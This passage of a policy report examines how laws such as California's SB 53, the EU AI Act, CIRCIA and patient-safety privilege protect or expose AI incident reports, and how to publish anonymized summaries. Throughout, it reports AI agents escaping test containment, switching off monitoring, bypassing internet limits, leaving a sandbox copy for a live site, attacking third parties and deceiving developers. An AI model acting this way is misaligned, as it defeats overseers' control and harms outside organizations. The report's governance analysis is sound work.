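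A use limit binds governments. The regulator may read the report but may not base a fine on it or offer it as evidence. The limit's value to the company depends heavily on whether the regulator may follow leads from the report. If the regulator learns from the report which week's logs to demand, and finds proof of a violation in them, a limit on using the report itself hasn't helped the company much. A limit that also covers evidence derived from the report is much stronger, but it can make a later case hard to bring, because the regulator may have to prove that it found all its evidence independently.

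Immunity from penalty protects the reporter from punishment for the event, even if the regulator can prove the violation from other sources. It does not require keeping anything secret.

American pilots get both a limit on how their reports can be used and a form of immunity. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using reports filed with NASA, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. Separately, an FAA policy waives the penalty when the agency learns of a violation some other way. The pilot must have filed a report within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes clipping the corner of a busy airport's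 airspace after another radio call blocked part of a controller's instruction. He reported it to NASA and received this limited immunity.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives reports only a public-records exemption. Section 22757.13(f), in the text published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and employees' disclosures under the law's whistleblower provisions.

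An exemption of this kind removes an agency's duty to release a record but does not generally forbid the agency from releasing it. Subdivision (e) also lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The subdivision does not require them to consult the developer, remove an employee's name or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient.

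The exemption may no longer apply once a report is transferred. A federal agency would answer requests for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and the developer would probably have to rely on that law's exemption for confidential commercial information. The California Legislature handles requests under its own open-records statute, which subdivision (f) does not mention. Neither route is likely to make many reports public, but a cautious company lawyer would take both into account.

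Section 22757.13 does not limit the use of a report in court. The Public Records Act, which the section refers to, does not change litigants' discovery rights. The Office of Emergency Services could resist a subpoena by invoking the state's privilege for official information received in confidence, but a judge would usually weigh that privilege against the need for the document. The privilege would not cover the developer's own copy.

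The section doesn't limit enforcement either. The "appropriate state agencies" can include agencies with the power to fine the developer. Subdivision (e) also names the attorney general as one of the two officials who may pass reports on, so the attorney general will presumably have them. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and those penalties also apply to a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. A developer that reported "our agent escaped because we skipped a check that our framework requires" could therefore be admitting to a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

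This is defensible for reports of deaths and disasters, because their purpose is accountability. It is harder to defend for reports of a model deceiving its developer without hurting anyone, which California also requires. Developers that accept the section's invitation to voluntarily report incidents with smaller models get only the same exemption as companies that had to report, even though they take on a legal risk they could have avoided by not reporting.

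### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule is broader than California's but protects against much the same thing. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code in particular, along with security interests, classified information, and the conduct of investigations and legal proceedings. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55(3) applies these rules to information that the developers of the most capable models send to the AI Office.

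Article 78 does not limit how authorities may use the information they receive. It is partly meant to protect their own investigations, so it helps enforcement as well as companies. Authorities may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law still applies. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement.

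Article 78 is also weaker than a full public-records exemption. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favors release. It would probably refuse a journalist's request for OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in while the inquiry was open, but might release the report later.

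Reports could also be disclosed in private lawsuits. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. The courts must protect trade secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act binds the authorities that apply the Act, so it gives a company no clear ground for refusing to produce its own copy of a report.

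### The US cyber-incident statute

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) both requires reports and protects them. Companies in critical sectors must report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The act leaves it to a CISA rule to specify which companies must report and when the requirement starts. Its protections cover voluntary reports as well as required ones.

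CIRCIA exempts reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local equivalents, so they stay exempt when one government shares them with another, which SB 53 does not ensure. It also bars courts and regulators from receiving a report in evidence, and litigants from obtaining it in discovery. The same protection covers drafts and other documents created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report, so a root-cause analysis that a company wrote for its own engineers and later attached to a report would remain open to discovery.

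The limit on use has a similar qualifier. Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information obtained "solely" through a report to regulate the company that filed it, including through enforcement. If a regulator learns the same facts from a newspaper or a victim, it may act on them. The limit also does not apply if an agency lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA.

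CIRCIA bars lawsuits against a company for filing a report, but it does not grant immunity for the incident itself, so customers whose data the company lost can still sue over the loss.

The statute rewards companies that report without being subpoenaed. If CISA has to subpoena a company that didn't report, it can pass what it obtains to the attorney general or a regulator, who may use it for enforcement or prosecution. An AI law could copy this quite easily by giving the protection only to developers that report by the deadline, not to those that wait for a subpoena.

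But Congress wrote CIRCIA for victims. When hackers attack a power company, few voters object to shielding the company's report. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents were the attackers. CIRCIA also lets federal agencies use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident, which makes sense when the attacker is an outsider. If an AI developer had to report an attack by its own agent, agencies could use the same exception to investigate or prosecute the developer. A legislature that copied the text unchanged would leave a large gap in the protection.

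### Patient safety: when a required record is also a protected one

In a two-tier regime, one law may require a document that another law keeps confidential. CIRCIA avoids this conflict because it creates both the duty to report and the protection for reports. American hospitals have been litigating such conflicts since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005.

The act built the voluntary tier that the Institute of Medicine had encouraged. Hospitals send reports for analysis to patient safety organizations, which the federal health department lists as qualified. The act protects "patient safety work product", which is mainly the reports and analyses that a hospital assembles for such an organization and sends to it, and the organization's own analysis. This material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and privileged in civil, criminal and administrative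 proceedings. The exceptions are narrow, and one allows disclosure of evidence of a crime after a judge has reviewed the material in private. Medical records and other information that exists separately are not covered by the privilege, even if a hospital sends copies to a patient safety organization.

The privilege applies against regulators as well as plaintiffs. Illinois's licensing department demanded Walgreens' reports of medication errors while investigating three pharmacists, but a state appeals court held in 2012 that the act protected the reports.

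Many states, however, already required hospitals to record or report incidents, and a nurse might fill in one form for both the state requirement and the hospital's patient safety system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a patient had died after elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and the patient's estate asked for the incident report. The surgeons claimed the federal privilege because the hospital had created the report within its patient safety system. But Kentucky's regulations also required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports. A divided Kentucky Supreme Court held that the information normally found in a state-required report was not privileged, wherever the hospital kept it, and told the trial judge to review the document in private and separate that information from the privileged content.

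The surgeons appealed to the US Supreme Court, which asked for the federal government's view. In May 2016 the federal health department published guidance that largely agreed with the Kentucky court. Under the guidance, records that a hospital must create or keep under another law are not patient safety work product, even if the only copy is in the protected system. Additional analysis that the hospital does voluntarily can qualify. The following month, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

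Kentucky's court then relaxed the rule. In *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), it held that a hospital may collect everything in one protected system as long as it also meets its duties to the state, including filing mandatory reports properly. If it has met them, the rest of the material, including the hospital's analysis, stays privileged and the judge need not review it. If it hasn't, the judge may review the material and extract the information the state requires.

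Other courts have reached different conclusions about which records the federal act protects. Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's supreme court held that hospitals could not use the act to withhold them. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that a document can keep the privilege even if a hospital also used it for something else. Nearly 20 years after Congress passed the act to remove fears about how reports would be used, a nurse filling in a form still could not be sure who would eventually read it.

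### Protecting the report and leaving the facts available

The hospital cases suggest a drafting rule for AI, which is to protect the report and its analysis but not the underlying facts.

If only the communication is protected, and not the facts in it, the authority can still obtain every fact it could have obtained had nobody filed, and the person who filed is no worse off for having done so. Protecting the facts as well would let a developer put its logs, or any other evidence, out of the authority's reach by sending them to the custodian first, and the mandatory channel would then be of very little use. With no protection at all, a near-miss report could be used against the company that filed it, and few companies would write one.

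In an AI incident, the agent's logs, the settings of the test environment, the alerts it triggered and the emails that staff sent at the time would all remain available to investigators. The engineer's narrative to the custodian, the custodian's follow-up call and the analysis written for the channel would be protected. A statute could achieve this with a few provisions:

- It defines protected material by the purpose for which somebody created it, and excludes any record that another law requires, wherever the company stores it.
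- It requires the developer to complete the mandatory report from original records, so that no required fact exists only in a protected document.
- It covers every copy, whether the company, the custodian or someone the custodian has warned holds it.
- It says whether regulators may follow leads from a protected report.
- It preserves the logs, since protecting a report without keeping the facts would leave investigators with neither.

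The last provision needs stronger logging rules than the EU now has. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs throughout their lifetime and retain them for at least six months, but it doesn't specify log fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or delegation to other agents. An attacker who compromises a system gradually could take longer than six months, and the earliest logs may be deleted by then. The EU has also postponed these logging duties until at least December 2027.

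The rule is harder to apply where the mandatory report must include analysis as well as facts. California requires only a short, plain description, so almost everything else could stay protected. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Under the reasoning in *Tibbs*, a legally required analysis could not also be privileged. A legislature that requires more in the mandatory report can therefore promise less protection when the same event is reported to the near-miss channel.

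A state legislature cannot fully protect reports in the United States, because federal law decides which privileges apply to federal claims in federal court. A California privilege, for example, might not hold in a federal antitrust or securities case. Full protection would need an act of Congress, as it did for hospitals.

The EU's aviation Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory and protects the people who report. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed events within 72 hours, and may report anything else voluntarily. Authorities and employers may use the reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability. Subject to national criminal law, member states must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report, and employers may not punish staff because of one. The protection does not cover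 willful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. The regulation mainly protects individuals. An AI law on this model would therefore protect engineers from the developer that employs them, which none of the four protections does by itself, but would leave open how far to protect the developer.

| Law | Public-records requests | Discovery in lawsuits | Use by regulators | Penalty for the event |
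|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Exempt under California's act | No protection | No limit | No immunity |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Confidential, but the Commission may have to release documents in the public interest | No protection | No limit | No immunity |
| CIRCIA | Exempt, federal and state | Report and its drafts protected | Limited if the report is the only source | No immunity |
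| Patient safety act | Exempt | Privileged | Privileged, with narrow exceptions | No immunity |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Restricted access | Depends largely on national law | Safety purposes only | Partial, for inadvertent breaches |

### Safe harbors and negligence

A safe harbor is a promise that a company which meets certain conditions will not face some or all of the usual legal consequences. In practice it usually means a use limit, immunity, or both. The pilot that GovAI proposes is one of seven recommendations in its brief. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, had proposed protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. For a voluntary version of the framework, it suggested that developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith. Unlike a safe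 harbor, the deposit would give companies something to lose by staying silent.

One objection to a safe harbor is that it shelters negligence. A company could underspend on its test environment, let an agent escape, report the escape and pay no penalty, while a competitor that had spent the money would gain no advantage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop that would give developers' other obligations force.

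Attaching conditions to a safe harbor can answer much of this objection. It could exclude serious harm, repeated failures, late reports and reckless conduct, as the aviation rules roughly do. It could also lapse if the developer did not fix the fault. GovAI's proposal pairs safe harbors with independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and follow-up on developers' plans to fix failures.

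But each condition also makes the protection less certain, and aviation's conditions fit companies badly. It is usually clear whether a pilot entered the wrong airspace by accident. By contrast, an AI developer chooses to test dangerous models, chooses how to isolate them, and sometimes removes safeguards for the test. If an agent attacks a third party during the test, the attack is inadvertent but nearly everything leading up to it was deliberate, so a lawyer could not confidently tell the developer that a safe harbor for "inadvertent" violations would apply. A safe harbor for AI would have to describe the covered conduct more concretely, for instance by protecting a developer that had followed its written containment plan.

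Another objection, that AI incidents are harder to detect, seems stronger. In a comment on CircleID's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, while a body overseeing AI would depend on what developers volunteer. Immunity is most useful to developers who expect to be caught, and one whose agent misbehaved entirely inside its own network may think discovery unlikely. Safe harbors would therefore probably work better once authorities can trace agents to their developers and inspect logs. GovAI also asks for more reliable tracing, which may matter more than the safe harbor.

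The White House has proposed something close to a federal trial run of protection from enforcement. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a story on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies on November 12 to cap regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. An unnamed official said the old standards for opening cases over cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a think tank's newsletter, describes at least 12 months of flexibility for companies that voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith.

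The two accounts differ on who would benefit. 金融界 presents the advice as an incentive for AI companies to report, while Newsroom America presents it as relief for companies harmed by AI-driven attacks. The second version would protect Hugging Face but might do nothing for OpenAI.

Both versions are advice to agencies about how to use their discretion. Neither binds states or private plaintiffs, and companies have reason to doubt how long the advice will last, since the same task force had been threatening developers only a month earlier. A pilot would be more convincing if a statute guaranteed that reports filed during the pilot stayed protected after it ended.

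Industry cannot supply the missing protection by itself. The Linux Foundation has proposed a confidential exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers", according to CircleID's article. Members could agree by contract not to reveal one another's reports, but a court or an attorney general could still demand them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, four days after the White House meeting, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit is a useful test of the four protections because it shows what a state does with a company's own account of an incident.

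The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance provision of its Civil Code in the caption, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger figure.

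The complaint relies on OpenAI's own statements. It cites the company's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and its claim that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's published finding that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

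None of this came through a protected channel. California had opened an investigation, and the state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). State officials had already said that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

A public-records exemption would have changed nothing, since OpenAI published much of the material itself and gave some of the rest to the state's lawyers. A privilege or use limit would have kept a confidential report out of the complaint, but not the facts the report contained. Investigators could still have asked OpenAI for facts such as how often its agents had escaped control, and they could have used the company's blog posts and Hugging Face's records. A use limit like CIRCIA's would have been especially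 weak here, because the report would not have been the state's only source.

Immunity might have removed some of the civil penalties. But a sensible safe harbor would probably exclude an event that damaged another company, and immunity for the break-in would not excuse misleading the public about safety. Immunity from penalties also would not normally prevent a court from ordering changes. Colin Lecher of the news site CalMatters reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, which could cost the company more than the fines.

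The complaint could still affect what companies write. A lawyer at another developer may well advise researchers to publish less after seeing a published finding about disabled monitoring quoted in a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. If that is right, the company is being sued partly because it was open about the problem.

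The state's account is nearly the opposite, that OpenAI disclosed too little. The California Department of Justice accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Both complaints could be fair, since a company can be open about research findings and guarded about incidents. The suit is mixed evidence that disclosure gets companies sued, because the case was also partly about what OpenAI withheld.

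Private plaintiffs had the same material. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the same competition law. They cite press reports of agents gaining access to an Australian health database, sending a false report to Philadelphia's police and getting around a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. Anthropic was sued even though it had notified the government agencies involved in its own incidents. Limiting how regulators use incident reports would not affect this suit, and a privilege for those reports would not protect the news stories that the complaint cites.

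Protection would probably have mattered most for the incidents that nobody outside OpenAI knew about. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. With a privileged near-miss channel, OpenAI could have reported the rest to a custodian as they happened. Other developers could then have learned of the faults without OpenAI's written analysis becoming evidence against it, although the attorney general could still have demanded the logs.

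## Publishing delayed and anonymized summaries

California and New York exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders will learn about reports to the mandatory channel mainly through official summaries. A good summary lets them see trends, check whether the authority acted on the reports, and understand the causes well enough to avoid similar incidents.

Counts by type of event are enough to show simple trends. According to Hoefer, a larger body of reports could also show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead to harm. Evaluators could then test for behavior that has occurred, and insurers could see which precautions work. To check the authority's work, readers need to know how many reports it followed up and whether developers fixed the faults. They also need a description of what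 went wrong if they are to learn about causes, but that is the detail most likely to reveal whose incident it was.

### California's annual report

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor an annual report, beginning January 1, 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from including.

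The law does not specify what the report must count or explain, so the office need not include categories, causes or corrective actions, or state how much it withheld. The office may have no causes to summarize unless it asks developers for more than the short description they must file.

The first report is due on January 1, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have published the report or a template. The public will probably be able to read the report, since the register has a space for a link to each one.

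The first report could be nearly empty. It may omit the year's best-known AI incident, the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below the reporting threshold. If the report lists zero incidents, readers won't know whether none happened, developers failed to notice them, or developers' lawyers decided that none qualified. The office could help readers interpret a zero by also publishing how many developers the law covers and how many reports it received but judged not to qualify.

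The summary covers only "reviewed" reports. The office need not review reports from the public, so some of them may never enter the statistics. A report that arrives in December may also have to wait for the next year's summary.

CalMatters points out that the public will not learn which models were involved. Legislators may learn more, since the office can send them individual reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. An anonymous count might be adequate evidence for deciding whether to widen the law, but it would be little help to a hospital choosing between two models.

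### New York and the EU

New York's first annual report is due on January 1, 2028, a year after developers there must start reporting. *Reporting* (2026), the relevant section of the law as published by the New York State Senate, contains the same anonymity rule and omissions as California's law. But New York's report must also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law that the office recommends. This allows the office to discuss causes but doesn't require it to. The recipients include the minority leaders of both chambers, who have more reason than the governor to ask whether the office did its job.

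New York can also expand its publication requirements without a new statute. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as reproduced by Public.Law, lets the office consider additional ones, including for information released after a critical safety incident.

The office is still small. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On November 10, the office opened a registration portal for large developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The article adds that neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies covered. Leaving them unnamed does little for anonymity, because few companies both train models above the computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year.

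Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not provide for an annual public summary of serious incidents, but the European Commission or a national authority could publish one under other powers.

### Why a dozen reports are hard to anonymize

Suppose five large developers file 12 reports in a year, and California publishes a table of them by quarter and by the four events in its definition. The numbers here are illustrative.

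| Event | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights, causing injury | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk that caused harm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of control, causing injury | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Deception of the developer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Seven of the 12 reports are alone in their cells, which is fairly typical for a table of this size. If the reports fell at random into the 16 cells, each would have about a 49% chance of being alone ((15/16)^11), so on average about six of the 12 would be.

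Suppose a newspaper reported in August that one company's agent had escaped its operators' control and injured a hospital patient. The table shows one loss of control in the third quarter, so readers can match the two. The match tells them little, because the newspaper had already named the company. But if the summary also gives the cause, the time the company took to notice, or the office's opinion of the repair, readers can attach those details to the company. An empty cell would suggest that the company hadn't reported the injury or had decided it didn't need to.

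Competitors can infer more from the summaries than other readers can, because each knows what it filed. A company that filed two of the three deception reports in the fourth quarter knows that the third came from one of four rivals. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that someone could do this deliberately, by filing crafted reports and combining them with the published totals to infer details of a competitor's incident. With totals this small, subtracting their own reports may be enough to do that.

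Outsiders can also identify companies from technical traces. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined activity on a public web security service. They linked at least some of it to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI, and dated three attempted hacks, including one against the University of New Mexico on May 25 and 26. Anyone with such a timeline could compare it with an official table, more easily if the table is broken down by month.

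### What merging, suppression and pooling cost

The office could make the example table safer in several ways, and each removes something a reader would want.

| Change to the table | What remains | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only yearly totals by event | 1, 1, 3 and 7 | The increase in deception reports in the fourth quarter |
| Also merge the three harmful events | 5 harmful events and 7 deceptions | Any way to tell stolen weights from loss of control |
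| Keep the quarters but hide every cell below three | One cell, containing three reports | Nine of the 12 reports, including all the harmful ones |
| Pool three similar years by event | 3, 3, 9 and 21 | Timeliness, since some incidents would be three years old |

Even in yearly totals, two reports are each the only one in their category. Merging the categories of harmful events solves this, but theft and loss of control need quite different remedies, and readers of the merged figure wouldn't know which to worry about.

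A minimum cell size hides the rarest events first, which are often the most serious. It is also easy to apply badly. Suppose the office uses yearly totals and hides the two rows with one report each, but still publishes the overall total of 12. Readers can subtract the published rows of 3 and 7 to learn that the hidden rows add up to two, and if the office hides only numbers above zero, each must contain exactly one. To prevent this, the office would have to hide another figure.

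The minimum should apply to the number of companies as well as the number of reports. If all seven deception reports came from one developer, publishing that count would disclose the developer's record to anyone who guessed its name. The office could require reports from at least three companies in each cell, but with five developers in total, few cells would meet that requirement.

Statisticians sometimes add random noise to the counts instead. Under differential privacy, the publisher adds enough noise that including or removing any one report barely changes the likely results. At epsilon = 1, a privacy setting often used in textbook examples, the noise moves a count by at least one about 37% of the time. An error of one hardly matters in a count of 400, but it could change a count of one stolen model to zero or two.

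### Coarse categories and descriptions of causes

*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. It acknowledges the drawback that rare combinations either identify somebody or are hidden by the noise and suppression. It also suggests giving different readers different levels of detail, so that a court or a team trying to reproduce an incident could see more than the public.

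This is sensible advice about privacy, but it conflicts with the Institute of Medicine's view that much of a report's value is in the narrative. NASA can publish narratives without names in its public database because pilots at many airlines could have written them. If an AI custodian published a detailed narrative about an agent escaping a cybersecurity evaluation, readers could narrow the source to a few companies.

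As a compromise, the office could publish separate tables of the year's incidents by event, by cause and by how the developer found out. This would identify fewer companies than a detailed cross-tabulation, but would hide whether the worst incidents had a common cause. Readers might learn that misconfigured test environments contributed to four incidents, but not whether those were the incidents that hurt people.

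The office could also write lessons that combine several incidents and omit dates, products and numbers. For example, "Monitoring alerts went to a team that did not work weekends" would be useful to every developer and could describe most of them. Writing such lessons would require an analyst who understood the incidents well enough to know which details mattered. Developers would also have to report details such as their weekend staffing to the office.

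### Delay and urgent alerts

Delaying publication mainly gives developers time to repair flaws before others read about them and gives investigators time to finish. It does little to hide a company's identity, since newspaper archives remain searchable. Under an annual deadline, an incident on January 2 may wait nearly a year for publication, while one in early December could appear within weeks, when the company may still be fixing the fault. It would be better to publish each summary a set time after the repair, perhaps six months, with an outer limit so that a company could not delay publication indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished.

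The basic facts of an incident are usually available before its causes. On August 4, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an account of agents that had exceeded the limits of its cybersecurity tests in late July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines why the company's model behaved as it did, followed on October 23. An authority could likewise publish incident counts soon after each quarter ends and causes when the analysis is ready.

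Early counts will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in July the company disclosed three break-ins by its models after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It wanted to disclose quickly, and its search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for the nonprofit METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An authority that published counts by year of occurrence would therefore have to revise past totals. It should say so in advance, so that readers don't assume models behaved worse when a total rises because of a better search.

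The median times from event to detection and from detection to notification are also worth publishing. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the delay. If the median time to detection fell from year to year, monitoring would probably be improving. A median across a dozen incidents would also reveal little about any one company.

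Some warnings can't wait for a scheduled publication. In Cable and colleagues' timeline, agents were targeting RubyGems from May 5, posting on the German wiki from May 24 and attacking Hugging Face from July 9. An annual report the following January would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but an earlier alert could have helped, even without naming a company. The agents used the web security service to get around limits on their internet access, and a custodian that knew this could have told every developer to check for traffic to such services. The researchers found this use going back to March 6 but published their findings on September 23, so an alert would have depended on somebody noticing much sooner.

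SB 53's provision on annual reports does not cover alerts. A legislature could require alerts within a few days whenever a fault is likely to affect other developers or outside organizations, and limit each one to what the recipient needs to do.

### Corrective action and an independent check

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would restrict agents' internet access, isolate its test environments better, invest more in monitoring models' written reasoning and tighten its incident response plan, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These are plausible fixes, but outsiders can't tell from a public promise whether the company carried them out.

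A summary could answer that question for all developers together. In the same illustration, it might report that developers promised repairs after nine of the 12 incidents and finished six, and that the office verified four. These figures would identify nobody and would show whether the office was following up. The office would have to ask developers for the information.

Outsiders would still have to trust the office's summary of reports they cannot read. The state could let an independent auditor compare the summary with the originals. Reading a dozen short reports would take perhaps a day. The auditor could confirm the totals, check the categories, and publish how many items the office had withheld and on which legal ground. Without those published counts, the office could more easily misuse the law's trade-secret exclusion to withhold information that is merely embarrassing.

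METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a useful model. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report begins by stating that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know that someone outside the company saw the redacted material and thought the conclusions stood without it.

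This kind of check can miss problems outside its scope. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the commentary on the investigation concerned what it had left out, including why OpenAI lacked better security and monitoring. An auditor asked only whether a summary matches the reports might approve it even if none of the reports explained anything. The auditor should therefore also say whether the office collected enough information to understand the incidents.

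### Accounts published by name

Some regulators in other fields publish names. Under an order first issued in 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and published data that named the companies. Companies could ask it to keep some fields confidential, including the narrative, so readers often could not see the full account of a crash. NASA does nearly the reverse, publishing the narrative without the names. NASA's approach is better for learning, while the road regulator's is better for holding companies responsible.

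Incident counts that name companies can mislead if readers don't know how active each company was. A company with more cars on the road will probably have more crashes. UK AISI avoided this problem by publishing the number of test runs alongside the number of incidents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the tests in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. But the institute cautioned that the 19 cases it identified were not separate incidents, and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The same events could therefore appear in a table as 19 cases, 10 runs or a handful of incidents, so a summary is hard to interpret unless it defines what it counts.

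Companies sometimes publish named accounts when no law requires it. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs each described how agents in Trajectory's tests had attacked Epoch's website. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff but accessed no private data.

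Neely (2026) summarizes both accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. They searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist and tried to inject commands into its database. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it twice. Trajectory also disclosed that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterward.

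An anonymized table would probably have reduced the manager's absence to "inadequate monitoring". The fuller account is more useful because another firm can read it and check who fills in when its own managers are away.

Neely argues that each organization was disciplined by the certainty that the other would publish. That seems right for this case, since Epoch had its own evidence and Trajectory gained little by staying silent. But a developer whose agent misbehaves inside its own network faces no such pressure, so the example may not extend that far. Neely also concedes that two reports are a thin base and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents, so most companies evidently don't find those reasons compelling.

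### Naming companies for serious harms but not near misses

There is a good case for publishing serious harms by company name and keeping near misses anonymous, based on a few differences between the two kinds of report. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted something close to this for hospitals.

1. Victims, hospitals and journalists often know about a serious harm already, so anonymity protects the company less and mostly hides the details of what the authority found.
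2. Companies must report serious harms anyway. Publishing their names may make the reports less candid, but it should reduce the number of reports less than it would in a voluntary channel.
3. People who buy or rely on a system have a strong interest in knowing which one hurt somebody. They can learn from a near miss without knowing whose it was.
4. Near-miss reports depend on trust, and one named report could discourage many others.

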